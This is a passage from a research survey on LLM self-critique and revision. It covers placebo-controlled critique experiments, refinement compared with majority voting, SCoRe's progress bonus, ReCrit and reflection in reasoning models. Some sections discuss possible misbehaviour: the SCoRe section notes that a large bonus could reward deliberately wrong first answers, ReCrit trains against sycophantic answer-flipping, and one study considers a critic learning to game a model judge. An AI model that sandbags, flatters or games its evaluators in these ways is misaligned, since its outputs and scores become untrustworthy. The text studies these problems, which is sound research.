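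The researchers tested two pairs of models on GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), 451 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and LiveCodeBench (1,054 competitive programming problems). In pair 1, GPT-5 mini revised answers by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In pair 2, Gemini 3 Flash revised answers by GPT-4o mini. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the effects in percentage points.

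| Test and pair | First | Direct | Blank | Revised | Re-solving | Scaffold | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, pair 1 | 61.6 | 76.3 | 74.7 | 79.3 | +14.6 | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| GPQA, pair 2 | 33.3 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 87.4 | +56.6 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| HLE, pair 1 | 12.6 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 20.2 | +4.9 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| HLE, pair 2 | 11.3 | 41.7 | 39.9 | 37.5 | +30.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, pair 1 | 50.6 | 61.1 | 87.0 | 83.9 | +10.5 | +25.9 | −3.1 |
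| LiveCodeBench, pair 2 | 28.5 | 43.1 | 86.0 | 78.1 | +14.6 | +42.9 | −7.9 |

On GPQA, revision raised pair 2's accuracy by 54 points, but Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher without seeing GPT-4o mini's answers. If the paper had reported only the first and revised scores, the gain would have looked like the result of collaboration. Revision fixed 110 wrong answers, and the reviser also answered 104 of those questions correctly in both the direct and placeholder conditions. For pair 1 the count was 35 of 51, so the first answer could have helped with a larger share of the fixes.

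None of the content effects on the multiple-choice tests was statistically significant. For pair 1 on GPQA, the reviser correctly answered 16 questions with the real first answer that it got wrong with the placeholder, and the reverse happened on seven. This is compatible with anything from no benefit to a gain of about nine points. For pair 2 on HLE, the average effect was small, but the reviser did better with the real first answer on 33 questions and worse on 44. Some of these changes are probably random, since the researchers left the models at their default settings and a model can answer differently each time.

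In programming, by contrast, the reviser did far better with an empty stub and review instructions than when it answered directly. It did significantly worse with real code from the weaker model than with the stub. For pair 1, this harm grew with difficulty, from 0.6 points on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones. Ning and colleagues suggest that the reviser keeps the weaker model's choices, such as a fragile way of reading input, instead of writing a sounder program.

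The reason an empty stub adds 26 to 43 points is less clear. The stub may turn the task into completing a submission, so that the reviser handles input and output more carefully. If so, the gain would resemble the format repairs described earlier more than the correction of an algorithm. The stub's function name was not the cause, because a fully generic stub worked almost as well (86.4% and 85.1%). However, the direct and blank conditions differ in both their instructions and the stub. Testing the review instructions without any code would help separate the two effects.

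When the researchers reversed the roles, so that the weaker model revised the stronger one's answers, the first answer helped. On GPQA, the content effect was +14.6 points for pair 1 and +26.8 for pair 2. On HLE, it was +2.9 (not significant) for pair 1, where the first answers were right only 18% of the time, and +12.0 for pair 2. On LiveCodeBench, it was +3.2 for pair 1 and +25.1 for pair 2. A weak reviser can gain a lot from a strong answer, even just by copying it.

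Even so, passing a strong model's answers to a weak reviser often lowered accuracy. On GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash's answers were 89.9% correct, but accuracy fell to 57.6% after GPT-4o mini revised them. That was still much better than the 34.3% GPT-4o mini scored without those answers. On programming, by contrast, its revisions raised the stronger model's score from 43.7% to 51.6%.

This experiment varies the first answer y0, not a written critique. The reviser reads y0 and replies directly with a new answer, adding two short reasons in the multiple-choice tests and no explanation in programming. The content effect therefore measures the value of y0. A critique c might be useful even where y0 is not, for instance by warning the reviser about the fragile code.

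The large re-solving effects also depend on using two different models. If one model both answers and revises, the first and direct conditions give it the same task, so its average scores in the two should differ only by chance.

### Refinement compared with fresh attempts

If a second attempt can succeed by luck, a fair test of critique and revision must give the method it is compared with the same number of attempts, or at least the same amount of computation. That method is usually majority voting, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen.

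In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for refinement. They had models write eight solutions to each mathematics problem, then put every solution through four rounds of rewriting, self-critique and correction before taking a vote. This beat a vote among eight unrefined solutions for all four models tested, with average gains over five test sets ranging from 4.5 to 12.5 points depending on the model. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had the most striking result, rising from 29.4% to 58.0% on MATH500's competition problems. The larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose only from 79.0% to 81.6%.

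These comparisons hold the number of solutions equal but not the computation. Each refined solution takes 12 additional calls to the model, so refinement uses 104 calls per problem, while majority voting uses eight. The researchers acknowledge that they did not give majority voting the same amount of computation. They did, however, have the model rewrite and correct its solutions with no critique in between. Qwen2.5-1.5B still reached 55.6% on MATH500, so about 26 of its 29 points of improvement did not depend on the critique. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, about five of the eight points remained.

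The critique probably contributed something. Accuracy was higher with it in nine of ten comparisons and equal in the other. But the differences were at most 6.7 points, and on the smallest test sets they amounted to one or two questions. The version with critiques also used more computation.

A correct answer can reveal little about the critique, as in an example that Bilal and colleagues present as a success. The problem asks for an angle in a triangle with AB = BC, and the right answer is 28°. In the second round, the model reaches 28° by a faulty argument. The critique is right that there is a mistake, but it proposes the equation 124 + x + 90 = 180, which would make the angle negative. The reviser does not use the equation. It starts over and gets 28° again, but its new argument is also wrong, because it treats the angles at B and C as equal when AB = BC makes the angles at A and C equal.

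Refinement compares less well in studies that equalise the number of tokens (words or parts of words) each method generates. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) counted all generated tokens, including those in critiques, and compared each method with majority voting at the same token count. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from each of two mathematics sets. Voting scored higher in all 18 comparisons involving self-inspection. Ten of these differences were statistically significant, but only two remained so after a correction for all 36 comparisons in the study. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried were still 3.6 to 10.1 points behind voting. The ordinary version of Reflexion never retried on the smallest model, because the model labelled all its answers correct.

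*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the earlier *Refining Over Resampling*, compared a revision method with majority voting at equal compute. The model revised each solution until a revision reproduced it word for word, then spent the remaining computation on fresh solutions. The first revision changed nothing in 49% of cases, and revision overall improved the accuracy of individual solutions by only 0.5 to 2.4 points. At the largest budget, the method matched majority voting on three of five mathematics sets and fell up to 7.3 points short on the other two, mainly because it collected about a sixth as many votes. However, it produced answers in less than half the time on a subset of MATH500, because the model can check unchanged text in parallel.

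These tests mostly involve small models and mathematics, where voting works well because a program can tell whether two answers are the same. Essays and proofs have no short answer to count, so majority voting can't replace revision for them.

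## Experiments that change only the critique

Researchers can find out what a critique contributes by changing only the critique and keeping the question, the first answer, the reviser and the scoring the same. Any systematic difference between the revised answers then comes from the critique. This is similar to a drug trial in which the comparison group takes a placebo, because being treated can help in itself.

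Four conditions are common. With no critique, the reviser gets the first answer and a request to improve it, so any gain comes from the second pass. A generic critique is a fixed text, such as a request to check the reasoning, that is the same for every answer. If specific critiques do no better, the reviser only needed general prompting. A shuffled critique is a real one that the critic wrote about a different answer. It has the usual length, tone and level of detail, so it shows how much those features help when the advice doesn't fit the answer. A matched critique is the one the critic wrote about the answer being revised.

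### The WritingBench control

Kim and colleagues tested all four conditions on WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, wrote the first responses and revised them. The critic was another copy of Qwen3-8B, trained with a reward based on the critique, the revision and the result together. The generic critique was a request to improve correctness, clarity, relevance and overall quality. For the shuffled condition, they reassigned the trained critic's critiques so that no response got its own. They scored every revision, including those that made the response worse.

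| Feedback to the reviser | Score after revision | Gain over the first score of 72.33 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.30 | +0.97 |
| Generic critique | 73.34 | +1.01 |
| Shuffled critique | 72.88 | +0.55 |
| Matched critique | 75.11 | +2.78 |

The gain from matched critiques splits into three parts:

2.78 = 0.97 (second pass) + 0.04 (general request) + 1.77 (matched text)

About 64% of the gain therefore required a critique of that particular response. Repeated evaluations of the same model in the study's main experiments had a standard deviation of about 0.1 point, so the 1.77 points are unlikely to be noise, but the 0.04 points probably are.

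Shuffled critiques did worse than no critique, presumably because they led the reviser to make changes that the response didn't need. Matched critiques beat shuffled ones by 2.23 points, but that gap overstates their benefit because part of it is harm from the shuffled critiques. Comparing matched critiques with the best control excludes that harm.

The size of the effect also depends on which model writes the critiques. With critiques from gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model without the special training, revision gained 1.49 points, only 0.48 more than with the generic critique.

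WritingBench's official evaluator, which is itself a model, scored the revisions. Another model's judgments had shaped the critic's training, so the critic might have learned to recommend whatever model judges tend to score highly. Shuffling the critiques partly rules this out, because advice that raised the score of any response would also have raised the score of a response it wasn't written for. The critic could still have given advice that fit the particular response but improved its score more than its quality for a reader. The study's human readers did not judge these four sets of revisions. They compared responses from the original Qwen3-8B and further-trained versions of it.

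A matched critique can also be false. In the remainder problem, the correct diagnosis and the incorrect "n+2 should be 5" are both matched critiques of the first answer. The control shows that the text of the critique mattered, but a relevant suggestion can improve an essay even if the fault it describes is imaginary. Testing whether the critique's truth mattered would require a fifth condition, with critiques that discuss the same answer in the same detail but describe faults it doesn't have.

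### Leaks, wording and overlap

Swapping one critique for another changes several things at once, and some recent experimental designs separate their effects. A critique that contains the solution, as in case E, can improve the final answer more than a generic one even if its diagnosis of the error is useless. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which uses a critic's feedback to train a student model, addresses this with two variants. In one, the student gets the reference answer without any criticism, and in the other, the critic leaves out any remark that would reveal the answer.

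The wording of feedback can also matter. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026), a study of machine translation, reverses the usual design by keeping the judgment fixed. A separate model rewrites the feedback in different forms and with more or less detail, but the score, main issue and recommendation stay the same. Any difference in the revised translations therefore comes from the presentation or the amount of supporting detail.

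A control can also share too much with the text it replaces. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined why small models repeat a tool call (a request to an outside program) that has just failed. The placebo was a record of a different failed call, but both were variations on one original and shared most of their text. The measured difference was therefore a lower bound on the effect of the exact call. Shuffled critiques have the same problem because some advice, such as "give more concrete examples", is reasonable for many essays. When a shuffled critique suits its new response, the comparison understates how much the content of critiques matters.

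### Revision with and without a critic

Other studies have only a no-critique baseline. Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, varied the sizes of the models that answer, criticise and revise. To test whether a critic helps, they compared the same reviser's results with a critique from their smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, and with no critique. The table gives the average gain across sizes of the answering model, then across sizes of the reviser. The last column gives the gap between the best and worst results when only the critic's size changed. Figures for the story task are differences in GPT-4's rating, and the others are percentage points.

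| Task | Gain from the smallest critic, answering model varied | Gain from the smallest critic, reviser varied | Gap between best and worst critic size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | +9.67 | +10.34 | 9.00 |
| Summarising news | +4.56 | +5.21 | 8.00 |
| Logic grid puzzles | +7.97 | +7.86 | 3.89 |
| Speeding up programs | +9.03 | +11.06 | 4.00 |
| Completing a story | +3.71 | +4.01 | 0.56 |

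Even a critic with 0.6 billion parameters helped on all five tasks. On four of them, having that critic made more difference than the choice among six critics with up to 32 billion parameters. The comparison is rough because the last column comes from runs that used the largest versions of the other two models.

The researchers conclude that additional computation alone can't explain the gains. Their baseline doesn't quite establish this, because the runs without a critique also skipped generating up to 700 tokens of critic text. They also didn't test generic or shuffled critiques, so some of the ten-point gain in meeting planning could come simply from being prompted to look again. On WritingBench, however, a generic prompt to look again added almost nothing to a second pass without one.

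*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with an agent that shops on a simulated website (WebShop) or carries out simulated science experiments (SciWorld). At three stages of training, the agent attempted each task once, then made eight new attempts with critiques and eight without. On WebShop, the attempts with critiques scored 5.4 to 7.5 points higher than the first attempt, compared with 0.2 to 0.8 for those without. On SciWorld, the gains were 2.8 to 3.8 points with critiques and 0.3 to 0.4 without.

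The critic saw the scoring rules and the official score of the first attempt, so this is not intrinsic self-correction, and the critiques could pass on information that the agent otherwise lacked. The critic was also instructed to make one or two high-level suggestions and leave out the details of the attempt. Such advice may suit most tasks in the same environment, so a critique of some other attempt might have worked nearly as well, which a shuffled condition would have tested.

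### Critiques as training material

A critique's content can also matter when a model reads critiques only during training. In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) had a large "teacher" model criticise a smaller "student" model's answers and write corrected solutions. They trained the student to produce each corrected solution from the question, its own first answer and the critique. At test time the student got only the question.

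To isolate the effect of the critiques, the experiment used three training sets built from about 10,000 problems, with identical first answers and corrected solutions. The first set contained the real critiques, and the second contained critiques of unrelated problems. In the third, every critique was the same message, stating that the answer was incorrect and requesting a corrected solution. The table gives the student's accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

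| Critiques in the training set | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 | 85.5 |
| Generic | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 | 85.7 |
| Irrelevant | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 | 85.6 |

Relevant critiques did best on the three sets of competition problems and irrelevant ones did worst, the same order as on WritingBench. There was no difference on the easier problems of GSM8K. The student already scored 85.3% there before this training, and training on ten times as much data raised its score only to 85.7%, so the critiques had little room to help.

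The gaps on the hardest sets rest on very few questions. AMC23 has 40 questions and AIME24 has 30, so relevant critiques beat generic ones by two questions on AMC23 and by between one and two on AIME24. All three training runs were tested on the same questions, so agreement between them doesn't show that the result would hold on other questions. The consistent order across three test sets is better evidence than any single gap.

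The comparison may also understate the value of good critiques. The teacher wrote the corrected solutions after writing its own critiques, and the student learned from those solutions in all three conditions. Some of the critiques' content therefore reached the student even when the critiques it saw were irrelevant. In a separate test on the full training data, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues left the critiques out. They report a relative drop of 114% on AMC23. A score can't fall by more than 100%, but the figure would fit a fall from 37.5% to 17.5%, since 37.5 is 114% higher than 17.5.

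*Form, Not Content?* (2026) found no such advantage in small models that write code. The researchers preregistered their plan, then turned criticism of the models' errors into prompts or small sets of added weights. They compared these with placebos that had the same form but mismatched content. They could not distinguish the real versions' effects from the placebos' effects, and a placebo scored highest among the versions with added weights. One possible reason is that condensing many criticisms into a general prompt or set of weights loses the details that make a critique useful for a particular answer. The study could also have missed a small benefit.

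### Earlier comparisons

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues had models revise the same summaries with a critique (conditional refinement) and without one (direct refinement). For larger models, both methods improved on the first summary, but an ordinary critique gave no clear advantage. Conditional refinement appeared to do better only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most likely to be valid and helpful, and choosing from more critiques seemed to help further. Because the reviser stayed the same, this trend suggests that better critiques lead to better revisions.

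However, the results were noisy, and writing extra critiques takes computation. When the researchers instead had the model write eight direct refinements and keep the one it rated best, this approach was competitive with the critique-based method and possibly better. Small models gained little or nothing from either kind of refinement.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a method for training models to avoid harmful responses. A model criticises its response according to a written principle and then revises it, and the revisions become training data. The researchers also tried skipping the critique. A model with 52 billion parameters, trained on human judgments of harmlessness, scored the revisions made with and without a critique. Small models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first, but for large models the critique made no noticeable difference. The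 researchers also read critiques by their 52-billion-parameter model and found that many were inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses.

Large models may have done as well without a critique because of how the revision request was worded. The request in the paper's example is to remove harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal content, which already specifies the kind of fault to fix. That fault is easy to find in a response that helps someone break into a neighbour's wifi. Anthropic kept the critique step partly because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent. But if a critique is inaccurate and the revision would have been much the same without it, reading the critique reveals little about why the response changed.

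Madaan and colleagues (2023) varied the feedback in Self-Refine. On code optimisation, the score was 27.5 with specific feedback, 26.0 with a generic message such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", and 24.8 with no feedback. Specific content accounted for 1.5 of the 2.7 points that feedback added. Generic feedback helped more here than on WritingBench, perhaps because the message named the one quality that the score measured.

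### When the content makes a difference

A critique can raise accuracy only on questions the reviser would otherwise get wrong. In the experiment by Ning and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash answered 89.9% of the GPQA questions correctly without seeing a first answer, so even perfect critiques could have raised accuracy by only about ten points.

Tasks differ in how easily a reviser can find the fault without help. In Yang and colleagues' study of model sizes, the first answer to one meeting-planning problem allowed 60 minutes for a meeting that required 75. The smallest critic identified this error, and the largest also identified that a second meeting began before the other person was free. Such feedback specifies exactly what to change, unlike a general request to improve the plan. The sound checker's feedback on Blocksworld plans, described earlier, helped in the same way, although equally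 exact feedback helped little with graph colouring.

Larger critics do little to improve revisions. Kim and colleagues replaced a smaller critic with a larger one in five comparisons. A model judge rated the larger critic's feedback higher every time, but the revisions improved by at most 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. Larger critics may not be much more accurate. When Yang and colleagues rated critiques of logic puzzles by hand, 64% of the smallest critic's critiques and 70% of the largest critic's contained no misleading advice.

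Better advice can also be harder to follow. For a story about martial arts and calligraphy, an 8-billion-parameter critic suggested local changes, such as adding a rival, and the reviser made most of them. A 32-billion-parameter critic suggested redesigning the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending all at once. The judge rated this second critique higher (9.00 against 8.33 out of 10), but the reviser adopted only isolated pieces of it and scored 3.50 for following it, compared with 8.75 for the first. Kim and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

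The reviser's strength matters more. Given the same critiques, larger revisers improved the responses by 0.31 to 0.56 points more than smaller ones, though they might also have done better with no critique. Weak revisers can make answers worse. With a 32-billion-parameter critic, Yang and colleagues found that revision made answers worse on average in 12 of 30 combinations of task and reviser size. They then read 50 cases in which the smallest reviser had made an answer worse and the largest had done better with the same critique. In 41, the small reviser had changed correct parts of the answer while trying to apply a critique that was not misleading. In the other nine, it had followed misleading advice that the large reviser ignored.

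A strong reviser may thus succeed whether the critique is true or false, and a weak one may fail even when it is true. Harder repairs need a stronger reviser, which could explain why critiques helped small models remove harmful content, which is often easy, but did not help them improve summaries. The content of a critique probably matters most to a reviser that can fix the fault but would not have found it alone.

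## Rewarding a model for revising its own answers

Models that haven't been trained to revise their answers often make them worse, so researchers have tried to train them to revise better. The simplest method is to have one model write both a first answer and a revision, and to reward it when the revision is correct. Kumar and colleagues tried this on competition mathematics with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both answers became more accurate during training, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answers. They use the term "behaviour collapse" for when a model learns to give the best first answer it can and then changes it little or not at all.

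A model can learn to copy its first answer because copying a correct answer and correcting a wrong one both earn a reward of 1. If the first answer is also rewarded, copying a correct answer earns 2, while correcting a wrong one still earns 1. A large model can learn to solve most of its training problems on the first attempt, which leaves few errors to correct. A model that rarely changes its answers also produces few successful corrections for the algorithm to reinforce. On new problems, some first answers are wrong, and the model hasn't learned to review them.

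### Why imitating good corrections failed

Kumar and colleagues also tried two methods of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example texts. STaR collects the model's own revisions and keeps only those that turned a wrong answer into a right one. Pair-SFT joins a wrong answer to a right answer to the same problem, as if the second were a revision of the first. In a variant of each, they added examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. The table shows results on 500 problems from the MATH set, as percentages of all problems. The last row is SCoRe, the method they developed afterwards.

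| Training | First answer right | Revised answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Every example in the basic STaR data corrects a wrong answer, so the model had no examples of when to keep an answer, and it changed more right answers to wrong ones than before. Adding examples in which a right answer stays right prevented most of these errors, but it also prevented most of the corrections. With Pair-SFT, these examples stopped both kinds of change completely.

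Fine-tuning has a second weakness, called distribution shift. The training examples contain the original model's mistakes, but the model makes different ones after training. During Pair-SFT training, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's first answers but worse at correcting its own. This also happened in programming. Pair-SFT raised the share of another model's faulty programs that Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%. But revising its own programs lowered the trained model's score by 1.8 points, whereas it had raised the untrained model's score by 3.0 points.

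### SCoRe and its bonus for progress

SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) dates from 2024 and has become a reference point for later methods. It trains the model on answers that the model writes during training, so the mistakes are mostly its current ones. The first stage rewards only the revised answer, and a strong KL penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. The model therefore can't earn its reward by improving its first answer and has to improve its revision. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the revision:

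bonus = α × (r2 − r1)

Here r1 is the reward for the first answer and r2 the reward for the revised one, each 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The multiplier α is positive and preferably greater than 1. With α = 2, the four transitions work out as follows:

| Transition | r1 | r2 | Bonus | Reward for the revision (r2 + bonus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right to wrong | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
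| Wrong to right | 0 | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Wrong to wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Correcting a wrong answer now earns three times the reward for repeating a right one. But for any given first answer, r1 is fixed, so a right revision earns 3 more than a wrong one whether the model started right (1 against −2) or wrong (3 against 0). The bonus therefore leaves the best revision unchanged and gives the revision more weight relative to the first answer and the KL penalty.

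A large α could also encourage the model to get its first answer wrong on purpose. The total reward for both answers is (1 − α) × r1 + (1 + α) × r2, so when α exceeds 1, a right first answer lowers the total. With α = 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3, and two right answers earn 2. This could be a problem if training credited the first answer with that total. Kumar and colleagues attach the bonus to the second attempt, and there is no sign that the model learned to make deliberate mistakes. Its first answers became more accurate on MATH, and on the programming test HumanEval their accuracy fell by only 1.3 points, or about two programs.

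On MATH, revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. The trained model fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.7%, and spoiled 2.3% of its right ones, down from 30%. The break-even point, the first-answer accuracy above which revision hurts, rose from about 24% to 86%. On HumanEval, by contrast, the gain from revision rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points mostly because the model fixed more wrong programs (15.2% of all programs, up from 7.9%).

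With the full method, revision raised accuracy on MATH by 4.4 points. The gain was 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus, so the bonus added 1.8 points, or nine problems out of 500. Training on single answers alone produced the most accurate first answers (61.8%), but revision then lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

SCoRe also compared better with majority voting than the untrained refinement methods described earlier did. With 32 solutions per problem, voting among independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Writing 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points.

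Later work adapts this two-stage training. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a model to write the code behind a chart. In the first stage, the model generates many revisions of the same initial answer, so differences in reward come from the revisions alone. The second stage trains the initial answer and the revision together. Reinforcement learning also needs some successful corrections to start from. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied GRPO to models that reasoned poorly in Korean and found that the training did not produce self-correction in that language.

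The bonus rewards progress regardless of the reason for it. SCoRe's reviser receives only a fixed instruction to correct any error there might be, with no critique of its answer. In the remainder problem, the revised solution replaces 8 with 1 before multiplying and gets 24, then 3, but it never identifies the faulty reduction of 192.

A second example in the SCoRe paper is a problem about how many different values (−5/8)^x takes when rounded down to a whole number. The first solution states that the values are all the integers up to 1 and concludes that there are infinitely many. The revised solution keeps nearly the same statement, but then lists only 1, 0 and −1 and gives the right answer, 3. This revision earns the full bonus, as does the one in the first example.

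### ReCrit: separate rewards for four transitions

A model that learns to correct itself may also learn to give way whenever someone questions it. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist this while still correcting their mistakes. The model answers a science question, receives short feedback and answers again. The system picks the feedback at random from supportive templates, which affirm the answer, neutral ones, which ask the model to verify it, and opposing ones, which challenge it. None of the templates contains any knowledge about the question. Because the tone doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, the model can't do well by always changing its answer after a challenge or always keeping it after praise.

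The reward is 1.0 for going from wrong to right, 0.6 for staying right, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1.0 for going from right to wrong. Xu and colleagues call the last transition sycophancy. Unlike SCoRe's bonus, these numbers change when a revision is worth making. If the first answer is right, keeping it earns 1.6 more than abandoning it. If it is wrong, fixing it earns 1.1 more than staying wrong. Let q be the probability that the first answer is right and s the probability that a proposed replacement is right. Changing the answer pays when

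1.1 × s > 1.6 × q

so the replacement has to be about 1.45 times as likely to be right as the original. With a reward for the final answer alone, it only has to be more likely.

The researchers tested two sizes of Qwen3.5 on chemistry (ChemBench), biomedical research (TRQA) and earth science (EarthSE). The table gives the share of all questions on which the model fixed a wrong answer or abandoned a right one after feedback, followed by its final accuracy.

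| Model and subject | Untrained: fixed / given up | ReCrit: fixed / given up | Final accuracy, untrained | Final accuracy, ReCrit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, chemistry | 1.0 / 1.5 | 16.5 / 6.0 | 53.0 | 61.0 |
| 4B, biomedicine | 0.0 / 1.2 | 18.0 / 7.0 | 23.8 | 35.5 |
| 4B, earth science | 0.0 / 1.6 | 22.8 / 3.6 | 37.6 | 58.0 |
| 9B, chemistry | 3.0 / 2.5 | 12.5 / 4.5 | 60.0 | 69.5 |
| 9B, biomedicine | 1.7 / 2.3 | 14.5 / 5.2 | 31.4 | 41.3 |
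| 9B, earth science | 3.6 / 3.2 | 13.6 / 4.0 | 44.8 | 56.0 |

Accuracy rose in all six comparisons, but in each one the full system also changed right answers to wrong ones more often. In biomedicine, the 4B model's first answer was right on only 24.4% of questions, and it then changed a right answer to a wrong one on 7.0% of questions. It therefore lost more than a quarter of its right answers, compared with fewer than one in twenty before training.

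The four-way reward itself probably did not cause the rise in correct answers being changed to wrong ones. On average over the three subjects, the untrained 9B model changed 2.8% of answers from wrong to right and 2.7% from right to wrong. A plain reward for the final answer raised both figures by about one point. The four-way reward, with its weights tuned and most of the credit placed on the second response, raised wrong-to-right changes to 8.1% and lowered right-to-wrong changes to 1.7%. These figures rose to 13.5% and 4.6% when the researchers added a "finalization module", a separate model that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses the final option. They introduced it to make answers consistent in form, but formatting alone should not have changed so many results, so the module probably re-solves some of the questions.

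Re-solving may also explain part of the remaining gain. Training acted mainly on the second response, so the model may simply have become better at answering science questions when giving a second response, even though ReCrit barely changed the accuracy of its first answers (the average fell from 39.2% to 37.9% for the 4B model and rose from 45.3% to 46.6% for the 9B model) and the feedback gave it no information. Giving the model the same prompt with a placeholder for the first answer, as Ning and colleagues did with untrained models, would test this.

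Some revisions contain good reasons. In one example, a model (either the 9B or the 4B) ranks chemicals by how readily they form polymers and puts two of them in the wrong order. After a polite request to check, it identifies a methoxy group attached directly to the double bond in one of them and reverses the two. It would have received the same reward for switching options without giving a reason.

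### How often reasoning models change their answers

Reasoning models do much of their revising in one long chain of text before the final answer. The chain may contain a first answer, some doubts and a second attempt, with no boundary between critique and revision. Phrases such as "wait, let me check" make it look as if the model keeps correcting itself.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often such checking changes the answer. They collected 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics sets and had another model mark every point where a chain reached a possible answer. People checked 426 of these marks and accepted 94%. The researchers counted the text between one answer and the next as a reflection. More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer, whether right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer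 into a right one. The text after the first answer made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the total, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

Those few points can still matter for a strong model. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Letting it continue therefore removed about a fifth of its errors.

Training with a reward for the final answer mostly improved the first answer, much as in behaviour collapse. In a 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflections by 0.1. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. Imitating corrections did not help either. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on datasets in which the share of chains containing a successful correction ranged from 0% to 100%. The chance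 of a right answer following a wrong one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen2.5 7B, with no upward trend.

These counts leave out corrections a model makes before its first complete answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for changes of strategy anywhere in the chain of reasoning. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO and used GPT-4o to label more than a million chains. Only about 6.3% contained a change of strategy. In mathematics, the smallest model was right in 14.4% of chains with a change and 32.7% of those without. Models may change strategy more often on hard problems, though, and comparing chains on the same problem cut the gap from 18 points to about 8.

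Asking for a second attempt worked better. The model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6% after a fixed message told it to reconsider. The message contained no criticism of the particular answer, so the model must have drawn on what it could already do or finished incomplete answers.

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of reasoning models. It separates reactive corrections, which follow a visible error such as a contradiction, from proactive ones, which begin with a doubt when no error is visible. Ordinary models almost never made proactive corrections, while reasoning models did so consistently. But the study counted only reasoning chains that ended with the right answer, so it shows that doubts can be useful but not how often they are.

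### Wrong steps in successful solutions

A reward based only on a reasoning chain's final answer treats any mistakes and corrections in the chain alike. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning mode switched off, and had a model judge each step. In solutions with a right answer, 350 of 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong, yet an outcome reward would reinforce them as much as the right ones. In solutions with a wrong answer, 1,622 of 3,252 steps (49.9%) were right, but an outcome reward would penalize them too.

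Half of the right-answer solutions contained at least one wrong step. This seems to conflict with the finding by Wang and colleagues that right answers to mathematical problems rarely come with invalid reasoning. Both can be true if many of the wrong steps were later corrected or never used. The judge may also have marked some correct steps as wrong.

To reward steps separately, Xie and colleagues use a rubric, a short list of things to look for in a solution to a given problem. GPT-5 writes it by comparing right and wrong solutions, and includes useful steps, common mistakes and optional good ideas. During training, a smaller model decides which items apply and which step each one concerns. The words in a step then receive

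advantage = outcome advantage of the whole solution + rubric advantage of that step

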